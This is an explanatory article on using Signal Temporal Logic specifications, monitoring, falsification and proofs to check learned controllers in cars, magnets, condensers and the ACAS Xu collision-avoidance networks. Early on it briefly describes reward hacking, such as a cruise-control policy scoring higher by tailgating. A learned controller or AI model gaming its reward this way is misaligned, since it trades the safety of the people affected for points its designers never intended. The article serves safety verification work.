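# Formal specifications as a safety layer for learned controllers in cyber-physical systems

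## Why write down what a learned controller must do

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on a physical process. Cars, aircraft, insulin pumps and chemical plants are examples. Engineers usually divide such a system into the plant, which is the physical process; the controller, which is the software that steers it; and the environment, which is whatever else can disturb it. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* introduces the subject with adaptive cruise control, one of the simplest cases. A sensor measures the gap to the car in front, the controller picks an acceleration, the car moves, and the sensor measures a new gap. The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which each affects the other's next step. The car in front belongs to the environment, and its driver may brake at any moment.

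Engineers traditionally wrote controllers by hand, starting from the equations of motion. In a learned controller, at least one part, often a neural network, is fitted to data or trained by trial and error. The network in a cruise control might choose the acceleration itself, or only estimate the gap to the car ahead from a camera image and leave the choice to conventional code. In both cases, nobody can tell from the network's weights what the car will do when the one ahead brakes hard in the rain.

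One proposal for making such systems safer is to write a formal specification, which is a requirement in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a program can check it. The requirement differs from the target that every learned controller already had during training, so writing it down is not redundant.

### What a reward and a test score leave out

Engineers mostly train controllers with either a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well, or demonstrations to copy. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither method has made learned robot controllers trustworthy. A controller trained on a reward may collect points in a way its designers never intended (reward hacking), and one trained on demonstrations may copy the examples but fail outside them (overfitting).

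A reward that sums points lets a controller trade safety for speed. Suppose a cruise control loses one point for each second with a gap below 10 m and gains two points for each second at the driver's chosen speed. If tailgating is the only way to hold that speed, the controller scores higher by tailgating. The engineer can raise the penalty, but enough points for speed will still outweigh a rare enough violation. A requirement that the gap never fall below 10 m rules out this trade. Deadlines are also awkward to express as rewards. A reward that depends only on the present gap cannot distinguish a gap that has been short for one second from one that has been short for ten, unless somebody adds a clock.

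Test accuracy also doesn't show when mistakes occur or how much harm they do. A camera network that is right on 99% of its test images and processes ten images a second will make about six mistakes a minute. If they are scattered, they may do no harm, because the next image corrects each one, but if they come in a row, a car at 30 m/s travels 18 m without a correct classification. Seshia, Desai and colleagues point out in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that some misclassifications matter more than others, and that one has to look at the surrounding system to know which. Test images also come from a fixed collection, whereas in a closed loop the network's output moves the car and so changes the next image.

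### The argument and its premises

The case for formal specifications is easier to assess in pieces. It needs at least these premises:

1. People can state precisely what the whole system must do, even when nobody can state what the network inside it must do.
2. One such formula can guide testing, serve as the goal of a proof, direct redesign or retraining, and be the thing a monitor checks during operation.
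3. A system that has gone through this is safer than it would otherwise have been.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) is the classic statement of the first premise. A verification tool needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to check. It either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, a concrete run that violates it. All three inputs are harder to supply when part of the system is learned. The network is large and may change as new data arrives. The environment may be rush-hour traffic, where nobody can list all the relevant variables, and a model that allows every conceivable behaviour by other drivers produces too many false alarms to be useful.

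The property is also hard to write down when the task is perception. For example, a specification for the module in a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects would have to define a human being in terms of pixel values. Seshia asks a similar question in lecture slides, "How do you specify 'a car'?" Nobody has an answer in logic. A hand-written recognition program would have the same problem, so the difficulty comes more from the task of perception than from neural networks.

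Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry think it may be unnecessary to specify the learned component if one specifies the end-to-end behaviour of the system that contains it. For example, "While the car is moving, it keeps at least a certain distance from every object" is a precise requirement that does not mention any component that uses machine learning.

A separate reason to state requirements at this level is that components that work individually can fail in combination. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous vehicle with a planner that drew a path, a safety system that braked hard when the vehicle strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited the turning rate at low speed to protect the hardware. Each is straightforward alone. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit kept the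 vehicle from following the path, so it headed for the barrier. The safety system then braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Analysis traced the fault to an unlucky choice of parameters. Checks on the separate components would probably have missed it, because only a requirement on the whole vehicle describes what went wrong.

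Specifying the whole system instead of the network has a drawback, though. Engineers normally verify large systems one component at a time, using a contract which states that the component guarantees one property whenever its surroundings satisfy another. A perception network without a specification has no such contract. Seshia and colleagues can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the system-level formula, but they say these constraints only indicate where to look for counterexamples and do not specify the network.

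A checker also needs to know the distance. In a simulator, any program can read the true value. On the road, the checker must get it from sensors, and perhaps from the same network whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) notes that verification techniques assume the positions of relevant objects are known, at least within some error bound, and lists this among the assumptions that break down for real autonomous systems. The first premise is therefore better supported at design time than in operation.

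A precise requirement can also be wrong. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks, one advising a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and one forbidding drivers to cross a solid double white line. Both are easy to formalise, but a car passing a badly parked vehicle beside such a line can obey both only if the lane is wide enough. Writing the rules down exposes the conflict early, but somebody still has to decide which rule takes priority. The people who approve a formula might also misread it, and experiments can show whether they do.

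Each of the three premises can be tested in a different way. One can test the first by writing formulas for real systems and seeing whether engineers agree with the verdicts, and the second by carrying one formula through several tools. According to Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, tools for reachability analysis, which compute every state a system can get to, typically take a set of forbidden states as their specification. "The gap is never below 5 m" translates directly, but a requirement with a deadline needs an extra clock in the model, so a single formula often needs several translations. The third premise requires the most evidence because one must compare a system with the specification to the same system without it, preferably outside a simulator. Satisfying a formula with a badly chosen threshold makes a team more confident without making its system safer.

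### Signal Temporal Logic

Formal methods traditionally give true-or-false verdicts, while machine learning uses numerical costs and rewards. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry noted this mismatch and suggested logics that return numbers as well as verdicts. Work on cyber-physical systems often uses one such logic, Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004.

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) builds on two earlier logics. Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), from the late 1970s, describes sequences of true-or-false observations with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to those operators, so that "eventually" can become "within 3 seconds", and works in continuous time. STL keeps the intervals and adds comparisons on real-valued quantities, such as "the gap is above 15 m".

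An STL formula applies to a trace, the record over time of a system's measured quantities in one run. The grammar is short. Here x is the trace, f is any function that turns its values at one moment into a single number, and a and b are times with a ≤ b:

```
φ ::= true | f(x) > 0 | not φ | φ1 and φ2 | φ1 U[a,b] φ2
```

U means "until", and the other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", F[a,b] φ, is short for "true U[a,b] φ". "Always", G[a,b] φ, is short for "not F[a,b] (not φ)". "φ1 or φ2" and "φ1 → φ2" (if φ1, then φ2) are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way.

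Each formula has a truth value at each time t. It also has a robustness value, ρ, which measures by how much the trace satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). When ρ is exactly zero, the trace may either satisfy or violate the formula.

| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) > 0 | f is above 0 at t | the value of f at t |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ) |
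| φ1 and φ2 | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ1) and ρ(φ2) |
| φ1 or φ2 | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ1) and ρ(φ2) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time from t+a to t+b | the smallest ρ(φ) in that window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time from t+a to t+b | the largest ρ(φ) in that window |
| φ1 U[a,b] φ2 | φ2 is true at some time s in that window, and φ1 is true at every time between t and s | for each s, the smaller of ρ(φ2) at s and the lowest ρ(φ1) between t and s; then the largest of these over all s |

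In the right-hand column, "and" and "always" take the smallest of the values they combine, and "or" and "eventually" take the largest. Strictly speaking, for continuous signals these are the infimum and supremum, which are the same as the minimum and maximum for a trace with a finite number of samples.

People who write specifications distinguish safety requirements from liveness requirements. In the words of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, safety is "bad things never happen" and liveness is "good things will eventually happen". Manganaris and colleagues give an office robot both kinds: it must never enter the conference room while the room is busy, it must eventually visit the break room, and it must keep returning to two offices forever. A finite recording can prove that the robot broke the conference-room rule, but not that it will never reach the break room, because it might still go tomorrow.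 Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, remark that an "eventually" without a bound is of little comfort to a client who is waiting for a response. Most useful requirements on a car or a pump have deadlines. A finite run can violate a requirement with a deadline, so for checking it behaves like a safety requirement.

### A five-point trace worked by hand

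Take this requirement for the cruise control: whenever the gap falls below 10 m, it is above 15 m again within 3 s. For triggers in the first four seconds of a run, the STL version is:

```
G[0,4] ( gap < 10  →  F[0,3] gap > 15 )
```

Suppose the sensor records gaps of 12, 8, 9, 13 and 16 m at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 s. The comparison "gap > 15" has robustness gap − 15. The arrow means "either the gap is not below 10, or it recovers in time", so its robustness is the larger of gap − 10 and the largest value of gap − 15 in the next three seconds. If the recording ends before those three seconds are up, the calculation uses only the samples that exist.

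| Time | Gap | gap − 10 | Best gap − 15 in the next 3 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 s | 8 m | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 s | 9 m | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 s | 13 m | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 s | 16 m | 6 | 1 | 6 |

"Always" takes the smallest entry in the last column, so the robustness value of the run is 1, meaning the car satisfied the requirement with a margin of one metre. If the sensor had misread every gap by up to 0.9 m, the verdict would still be "true". If the last gap had been 14 m instead of 16 m, the entry for 1 s would have been −1, and the run would have violated the formula by one metre.

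A robustness value is more useful than a pass/fail verdict because a search program can use it to measure whether it is getting closer to a violation. Falsification relies on this to search for inputs that drive the value below zero. However, the value reflects only the worst moment of a run, so a run with one near-violation and a run with fifty can score the same. And if a formula combines metres with kilometres per hour, the minimum compares quantities with no common unit, so the engineer's choice of scale determines which part of the requirement dominates.

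### Monitoring after a run and during it

A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports whether the specification holds. An offline monitor works on a finished recording, as in the table. An online monitor works during the run, updates its result with every new sample, and often has to report before the formula's time windows have closed.

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) handles this by computing an interval instead of a single number. The interval runs from the worst robustness value that any continuation of the run could produce to the best. If the whole interval lies above zero, the formula is true whatever happens next, and if it lies below zero, the formula is false. If zero lies inside the interval, no monitor can reach a verdict without more information about the future.

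In the example, suppose the sensor can report gaps from 0 to 100 m. After each of the samples at 0, 1 and 2 s, the interval is −10 to 85. The lower end corresponds to a gap that drops to zero and stays there, and the upper end to a gap that jumps to 100 m and stays there. The sample at 3 s closes the window that began at 0 s, which fixes that window's value at 2, and the interval shrinks to −10 to 2. At 4 s the gap reaches 16 m and the interval narrows to the single value 1. The monitor can stop then, although the formula's last window runs until 7 s.

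An offline monitor needs a convention for windows that the recording cuts off. The table uses the one adopted by Bartocci and colleagues, in which "eventually" counts as satisfied only if the event occurs before the recording ends, and "always" counts as satisfied if nothing breaks it before then. In the table, the offline and online methods agree. They would differ if the gaps were 12, 8, 9, 16 and 9 m. The gap would be short again at the final sample with no recovery on record, so the offline monitor would return "false" with a value of −1. The online interval would be −1 to 1, which is undecided. That seems the fairer report, because the car would still have three seconds to recover.

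Deciding early is useful in design work, where one simulation can take hours. Deshmukh and colleagues stopped simulations as soon as the interval determined the verdict, which saved 10–20% of simulation time in most of their experiments, with an overhead below 1%. Deciding early enough is harder on the road, where a warning is useful only if it comes before the violation. The interval method is slow to warn because it allows for unrealistic futures, such as a gap that grows from 9 m to 100 m in a second. A monitor with a model of the car can rule these out. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents one that computes in advance the sets of states from which the formula can still be satisfied, so while running it only has to check whether the current state is in the right set. The advance computation remains difficult for highly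 nonlinear systems with long time windows, which are common in driving.

### What a test, a statistical guarantee and a proof each establish

Claims based on the same formula can differ greatly in strength. A negative robustness value in a test shows conclusively that the system violates its specification in that run. A positive value also applies only to the run tested. If a falsification tool tries thousands of runs and finds no violation, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan class the outcome as inconclusive, because an untested run could still violate the specification.

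A statistical guarantee covers untested runs, but only if they come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If 3,000 independent runs from one distribution contain no violation of the formula, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation in another run from that distribution is below about 1 in 1,000. This is not nearly enough for cars. Fulton and colleagues call a purely statistical case for safety intractable because it needs an unrealistic amount of driving and has to be redone after even a slight modification to the system. Their objection applies most strongly to driving on real roads. Simulated runs are easier to collect, but the guarantee then covers only the simulator's distribution of traffic, and somebody has to argue that real traffic resembles it.

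A proof covers every run of a model, from all starting states and under all permitted inputs. Reachability analysis provides such a proof by computing a set that is certain to contain every state the model can enter. The model is safe if this set contains no forbidden states. Otherwise the result may be inconclusive, because the set usually includes states the model cannot enter. Determining whether a system can reach a forbidden state is undecidable in general, even for quite simple systems that mix continuous motion with switching, so no tool can succeed on all of them. Verification of learned controllers has progressed, but its scale is still modest. In the 2026 round of a friendly competition for verification tools, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in the category for systems with neural-network controllers (Sasaki et al., 2026).

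The word "model" carries most of the weight. Bartocci and colleagues hold that complete formal verification of a cyber-physical system is impossible, if not meaningless, because no exact model of the physical part exists. That is compatible with a perfectly valid proof, as an example from Fulton and colleagues makes clear. A car approaches a stop sign at speed v. It can brake at rate b and accelerate at rate A, and its controller makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the distance d to the sign satisfies

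```
2·b·d ≥ v² + (A + b)·(A·ε² + 2·ε·v)
```

The v² term is the ordinary stopping distance. The rest allows for one more interval of acceleration before the controller can react. A theorem prover can establish that a car obeying this rule never passes the sign, for any number of choices over any length of time. At 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the rule forbids accelerating within about 11.4 m of the sign.

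Suppose a camera network supplies d, and it estimates 16 m when the sign is 11 m away. The rule permits acceleration, and a tenth of a second later even full braking would carry the car about 40 cm past the sign. The theorem is still true, but it assumes that d is correct. Wrong values for the brakes or for other drivers' behaviour can make a proof inapplicable in the same way. Fulton and colleagues therefore want autonomous systems to state such modelling assumptions explicitly and keep checking them at runtime, so that a monitor handles part of what the proof would otherwise have to establish.

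## Searching for violations in a gearbox model and in neural controllers

Falsification, the search for a run with a negative robustness value, is the easiest way to use a formula. It needs a simulator but no equations, so it works on both neural and hand-written controllers. Engineers can use the runs it finds to debug or retrain the controller.

### Ten numbers and a speed limit

The standard teaching example is a car with an automatic transmission, a conventional model with nothing learned in it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through it in detail. The model takes a throttle signal (0 to 100) and a brake signal (0 to 325) and computes speed, engine speed and gear for 50 seconds from a standing start. The requirement is that speed, in the model's own units, stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

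```
G[0,20] speed ≤ 120
robustness = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 s)
```

A driver can move a pedal in infinitely many ways, so the search works with a few control points. Here there are seven for the throttle and three for the brake, evenly spaced over the 50 seconds, and the program interpolates between them. One test is therefore a list of ten numbers. These two tests differ only in the last four throttle settings:

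| Throttle control points | Brake | Highest speed in first 20 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 throughout | 119.6 | about 0.4 |
| 100 throughout | 0 throughout | 120.2 | about −0.2 |

The run in the top row nearly violates the specification. The third throttle point falls at 16.7 s and the fourth at 25 s, so the throttle starts to close 3.3 s before the 20 s window ends, and the car passes 120 only after the window is over. Keeping the throttle open produces a counterexample.

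A search program has to get from an arbitrary list of ten numbers to one like the bottom row. Simulated annealing, one of the oldest methods, does it as follows:

1. Pick ten numbers at random within their ranges, simulate, and compute the robustness value.
2. Change the numbers slightly and simulate again.
3. If the value fell, keep the new numbers. If it rose by Δ, keep them anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T).
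4. Repeat from step 2 with a smaller T, and stop at a negative value or when the budget of simulations runs out.

T is called the temperature. At T = 1, the program accepts about 61% of changes that make the value worse by 0.5, and at T = 0.1 it accepts less than 1% of them. Accepting some bad moves early lets the search leave a region that contains no violation but where every small change makes the value worse.

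### Why the value is hard to minimise

The minimum and maximum operations in the robustness value create kinks, where its slope changes abruptly, and usually several local minima, so methods that follow the slope downhill work badly. Discrete quantities make the search harder still. The gearbox benchmark has four requirements of the type "after a shift into first gear, the car stays in first gear for 2.5 s". Because gears are whole numbers, the robustness value can stay at a fixed level such as 0.5 over a wide range of inputs. Most changes to the throttle then leave the value unchanged, and the program has no direction to follow.

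Mixed units also misdirect the search, a problem that Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) discuss in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Suppose the car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm). A run peaks at 80 and 4,650 rpm, so the margins are 40 and 100. The search tries to reduce the smaller margin, so it will work on speed, although speed is a third below its limit and the engine is within about 2% of its own. Engineers can rescale each quantity by its range, but they may not know the range beforehand.

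A conjunction can mislead a search even when the scales match, because the program will keep breaking one requirement if it is much easier to break than the others. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving system that has to keep its heading within 90° and stay within 2 m of the centre line.

Each evaluation requires a simulation. If each simulation takes an hour, 1,500 of them take two months. Neural controllers add to the simulation time, since the ones Shi and colleagues cite take 4 to 50 times as long to execute as linear controllers.

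### Choosing the next input

Most research on falsification tries to find violations with fewer simulations. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness value for untried inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates an input where the predicted value is low or the uncertainty is high. This requires few simulations with ten inputs but scales poorly to many more.

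A surrogate model imitates the system itself. ARIsTEO, for example, uses a few recorded runs to fit an approximation that takes little computation to simulate, searches it for a violation, and tests the violating input on the original system. If the violation does not occur there, ARIsTEO adds the new run to the data and refines the approximation. FReaK instead fits a linear model, for which a solver can compute the reachable states and the least robust trajectory. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) offers a neural network or a decision tree as the surrogate, and includes the tree because training and searching a network takes a lot of computation.

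The tool ForeSee uses tree search to avoid comparing signals on different scales, such as rpm and speed. It treats the formula as a tree of subformulas, computes a numerical margin only for a chosen sequence of them, and evaluates the rest as true or false. It chooses the sequence with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries branches at random and returns more often to the ones that did well.

Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, train one network to predict the robustness value and a second to turn random noise into inputs with low predicted robustness.

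### Trained controllers against traditional ones

Engineers developed most of these methods for hand-written controllers. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) asked whether the methods carry over to learned ones. They collected nine industrial systems with traditional controllers, including cruise control, lane keeping, parking, a chemical reactor, engine fuel control, a steam condenser and a water tank. They trained replacement controllers by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward. They usually tried several training algorithms per system.

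They began with 100 random inputs per system. The traditional controllers did at least as well as the trained ones on the hard safety requirement in seven of the nine systems. The trained ones did better on the condenser and the water tank, where the traditional controllers overshot. Random inputs broke few of the controllers, so Song and colleagues then ran four search algorithms from two established tools, with 30 trials each and up to 300 simulations per trial. These are some of the results, as the number of trials out of 30 that found a violation:

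| System and controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, traditional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reactor, each of three trained controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, traditional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, each of two trained controllers | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fuel control, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, trained with the algorithm PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
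| Cruise control, traditional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, trained with the algorithm TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The table supports a narrower conclusion than Song and colleagues' claim that existing falsifiers are not effective enough on trained controllers. On the trained fuel controller, simulated annealing and SOAR certainly missed violations, because Nelder–Mead found them in every trial. The pattern is reversed on the traditional fuel controller, so a poor match between algorithm and system is not limited to neural networks. The experiment cannot show whether the zeros for the trained reactor controllers mean that four algorithms failed or that there were no violations to find. Both trained parking controllers failed on the first simulation of every trial.

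Since each kind of controller had its strengths, Song and colleagues also built hybrids for four of the systems. One design picks a controller at random every 0.1 s or 1 s, another averages the two outputs, and a scenario-dependent design switches by rule. For example, a rule might use the controller that recovers faster when the error is large and the more accurate one when the system is steady. They recommend the scenario-dependent design, which did best in most cases across all their measures, including tracking error and recovery.

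The scenario-dependent hybrid did less well on falsification alone. Over the four algorithms' 120 trials on the reactor, it failed in 25 and the averaging hybrid failed in 1. Both did much better than the traditional controller, which failed in 118, but the trained controllers on their own never failed. In cruise control the scenario-dependent hybrid failed in 13 trials, more than any other hybrid but fewer than the traditional controller's 21. The results of random switching depended heavily on how often the controller switched. For fuel control, switching every second led to violations in 29 of 30 trials with one algorithm and in all 30 with another, while switching every tenth of a second led to none. An engineer cannot infer a hybrid's safety from the safety of the controllers it combines.

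Researchers have since built falsifiers specifically for neural controllers. FalsifyAI, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), was the first to use coverage, a measure of how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised. Its outer loop favours inputs that raise coverage, and an inner loop searches near the promising ones for lower robustness values. Synthify, Shi and colleagues' tool, replaces the network with a short program of one or a few linear controllers that approximates it, so simulations take less computation. It usually tries to violate the most promising part of a conjunction, but sometimes picks a part at random so that it does not keep violating the same requirement. On eight systems, it had an 83.5% higher success rate than Ψ-TaLiRo, a widely used falsifier, for the same number of trials, and found a first violation 12.8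 times faster.

In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) compared the block diagrams of eight systems from the 2022 benchmark. The trained versions had on average 25.7% more core blocks and 20.5% more connections, so any method has more to analyse.

### The competition in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition that compares falsification tools on shared benchmarks. Each tool gets ten attempts at each requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and the organisers rerun the reported inputs where their checker supports the benchmark. The reruns matter because some counterexamples from FalCAuN, an entrant that evaluates formulas only at sampled moments, did not violate the requirements when the organisers evaluated them under the standard semantics.

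Eight tools took part in ARCH-COMP in 2026. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) declares no winner, because each tool has weaknesses and several did not attempt every benchmark. FReaK did not enter, though it had the best result on 20 of the 21 requirements in Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison with the 2025 round.

Two of the benchmark systems have neural controllers. In one, a network holds a magnet at a reference position above a coil. Whenever the magnet is off by more than a tolerance (0.005 plus 3% of the reference), it must return to within the tolerance in two seconds and stay there for one second. This requirement is easy to violate when tools may choose the shape of the input signal. Random sampling found a violation in all ten attempts, after 38.6 simulations on average. With 4% instead of 3%, random sampling never succeeded, while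 ForeSee succeeded in nine of ten attempts. The other system is a steam condenser with a recurrent network. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 s, and no tool found a violation of this requirement in 2026.

### A language model proposes the inputs

All the numerical methods start without information about what the inputs mean. They treat the throttle as dimension 1 and the brake as dimension 8, and must find by trial and error that the throttle makes the car go faster. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' LLM-Falsifier uses a large language model to choose the inputs. The prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten runs with their robustness values. For each run, it also includes sampled output values and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness value. For the near miss above, that is 20 s, when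 the speed was 119.6. The model outputs ten numbers, the simulator runs with them as inputs, and the result is added to the next prompt.

For the speed-limit requirement, the LLM's first proposal is full throttle and no brake, which violates the limit. Across 21 ARCH-COMP requirements, LLM-Falsifier beat the best 2025 tool on 12 and tied it on two. In every run, it violated six requirements on the first simulation. A numerical optimiser could do that only by luck, because it has no information before its first simulation. LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations per run, while the other tools were allowed 1,500.

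To see which information helped, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a smaller model, adding the contents of the prompt step by step. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful runs, with the number of successful runs out of ten in brackets. The low-revs rule requires speed to stay below 50 for the first 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s. The last column gives results for a nested requirement on the gaps in a line of five cars.

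| Prompt contains | Speed limit | Low-revs rule | Line of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered inputs and robustness values | 25.2 (9) | 60.2 (5) | 12.0 (10) |
| + names and formula | 1.4 (10) | 50.7 (9) | 59.0 (5) |
| + output values | 1.4 (10) | 14.2 (10) | 49.5 (4) |
| + critical time | 1.2 (10) | 9.3 (10) | 29.0 (7) |

For the speed limit, nearly all of the gain came from the names and the formula, but these were added together, so their separate effects are unknown. The low-revs rule is harder because the driver has to gain speed early without revving the engine. For that rule, the output values helped most, and the critical time helped further. For the line of cars, the names and formula made the search much worse, and the extra information only partly offset this.

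Not every quick success depended on understanding the names, either. One of the six requirements violated on the first simulation concerns the magnet's first three seconds. The smaller model found a violation of it on the first simulation even when given only numbered inputs and their ranges, so a simple guess, such as a constant reference, is probably enough.

The remaining results for learned controllers are discouraging. On the magnet's 3% requirement, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one run of ten, after 97 simulations. Random sampling succeeded in every run, after 38.6 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier found no violation of the 4% version or of the condenser's requirement. It also failed on two of the four gear-shift rules, where the robustness value has plateaus. The small simulation budget may explain part of this. GLLMPro, another tool that uses a language model to generate inputs,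 entered the 2026 competition with 1,500 simulations per attempt and a fixed input format, and it violated the 4% requirement in all ten attempts. Like LLM-Falsifier, it found the full-throttle counterexample on its first simulation but did poorly on the gear rules. On the rule for fourth gear, it needed 161 simulations on average, compared with 47.9 for random sampling.

Running fewer simulations does not always save time or money. With the strongest model, LLM-Falsifier took about 82 seconds per step on the gearbox, so the method is best suited to systems that are slow to simulate.

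### Optimal control of a levitating magnet

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, get much further with the magnet by learning how it moves. Their method, FalConN, runs one experiment with a random input and fits a neural network to the rate of change of the magnet's state. It then looks for a short algebraic expression that behaves like the network. With explicit equations, finding a violation becomes an optimal-control problem: choose the reference signal that drives the robustness value as low as possible. A solver for such problems needs slopes, so FalConN replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation:

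```
min(a1, ..., am) ≈ −(1/k) · log( e^(−k·a1) + ... + e^(−k·am) )
```

With k = 2, the value FalConN uses, the smooth minimum of 1 and 2 is about 0.94. A larger k brings it closer to 1 but makes the kink sharper again. The solution may violate the requirement only because of this approximation or an error in the learned equations, so FalConN replays it on the real system (here, the original simulation). If the requirement holds there, FalConN adds the run to the training data and repeats the cycle.

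FalConN found violations of the 3% requirement in all ten runs, using 3.0 experiments on average, and of the 4% requirement in all ten runs, using 2.4. FReaK, the best competitor on the 4% requirement in the 2024 round of ARCH-COMP, had needed 30.9. For the requirement on the first three seconds, FalConN found a violation within the limit of ten experiments in six of ten runs.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the competition's rules require at least three seconds between jumps in the reference when tools choose their own signals, while Kötz and colleagues let the solver choose any signal within its bounds. The solver's counterexamples to the 3% and 4% requirements rely on rapid changes in the reference. If the reference changes again within two seconds, even a very good controller may not have time to settle. Such a run violates the formula, but the fault may lie in the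 formula or the permitted inputs, so an engineer would have to work out where the fault lies before changing the network.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation is inconclusive, and the ARCH-COMP results show how much it can miss. In ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each, random sampling found no violation of the gearbox model's speed limit. Those 15,000 simulations justify 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 5,000 inputs from the sampled distribution break the limit. That bound is probably correct, but holding the accelerator down still breaks the limit. Independent random settings almost never combine a wide-open throttle at several successive points with no braking, but drivers routinely do this when joining a motorway.

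More sophisticated searches also miss violations. No tool that tried the condenser requirement in 2026 found a violation, but in 2025 FReaK had found one in all ten attempts, with an average of 45.1 simulations. Unlike most methods, Part-X estimates what share of the inputs leads to a violation. On a benchmark in which an F-16 fighter must avoid hitting the ground, its 95% upper bound for that share was zero. It found no crash, but other entrants found one in all ten of their attempts.

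The three trained reactor controllers for which Song and colleagues found no violations may therefore be safe, or a better search may find a violation. More sampling would raise confidence in them, but Corso and colleagues point out that proving the absence of failures in a black box could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. A proof has to use the network's weights and the equations of the process it controls.

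## Proving and disproving the safety of a neural collision-avoidance system

The standard test case for proofs about neural controllers is a set of networks that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that these networks prevent collisions, but found cases where the aircraft collide.

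### A rule table compressed into 45 networks

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which follows if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numbers instead. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the designers of ACAS X compute the table. They divide encounters between two aircraft into a finite set of states, assign a large penalty to a collision and small ones to alerts, and work backwards from the moment of collision to find the expected penalty for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

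ACAS Xu is the ACAS X variant for unmanned aircraft, and the early prototype discussed here advises only turns. Its table needs more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to approximate the table and found that they performed as well as the table in simulation. A set of 45 networks needs less than 3 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size.

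The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It has a separate 300-neuron network for each of the 45 combinations of previous advisory (five options) and time (nine values). Each network uses the other five inputs to score five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak turn left or right at 1.5° per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3° per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

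### How Reluplex checks a single evaluation

The first proofs about these networks concerned single evaluations, in which one set of inputs produces one set of scores. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated ten such properties in *Reluplex*. The best known, φ3, requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is approaching and straight ahead, meaning 1,500 to 1,800 ft away and within about 3.4° of the nose.

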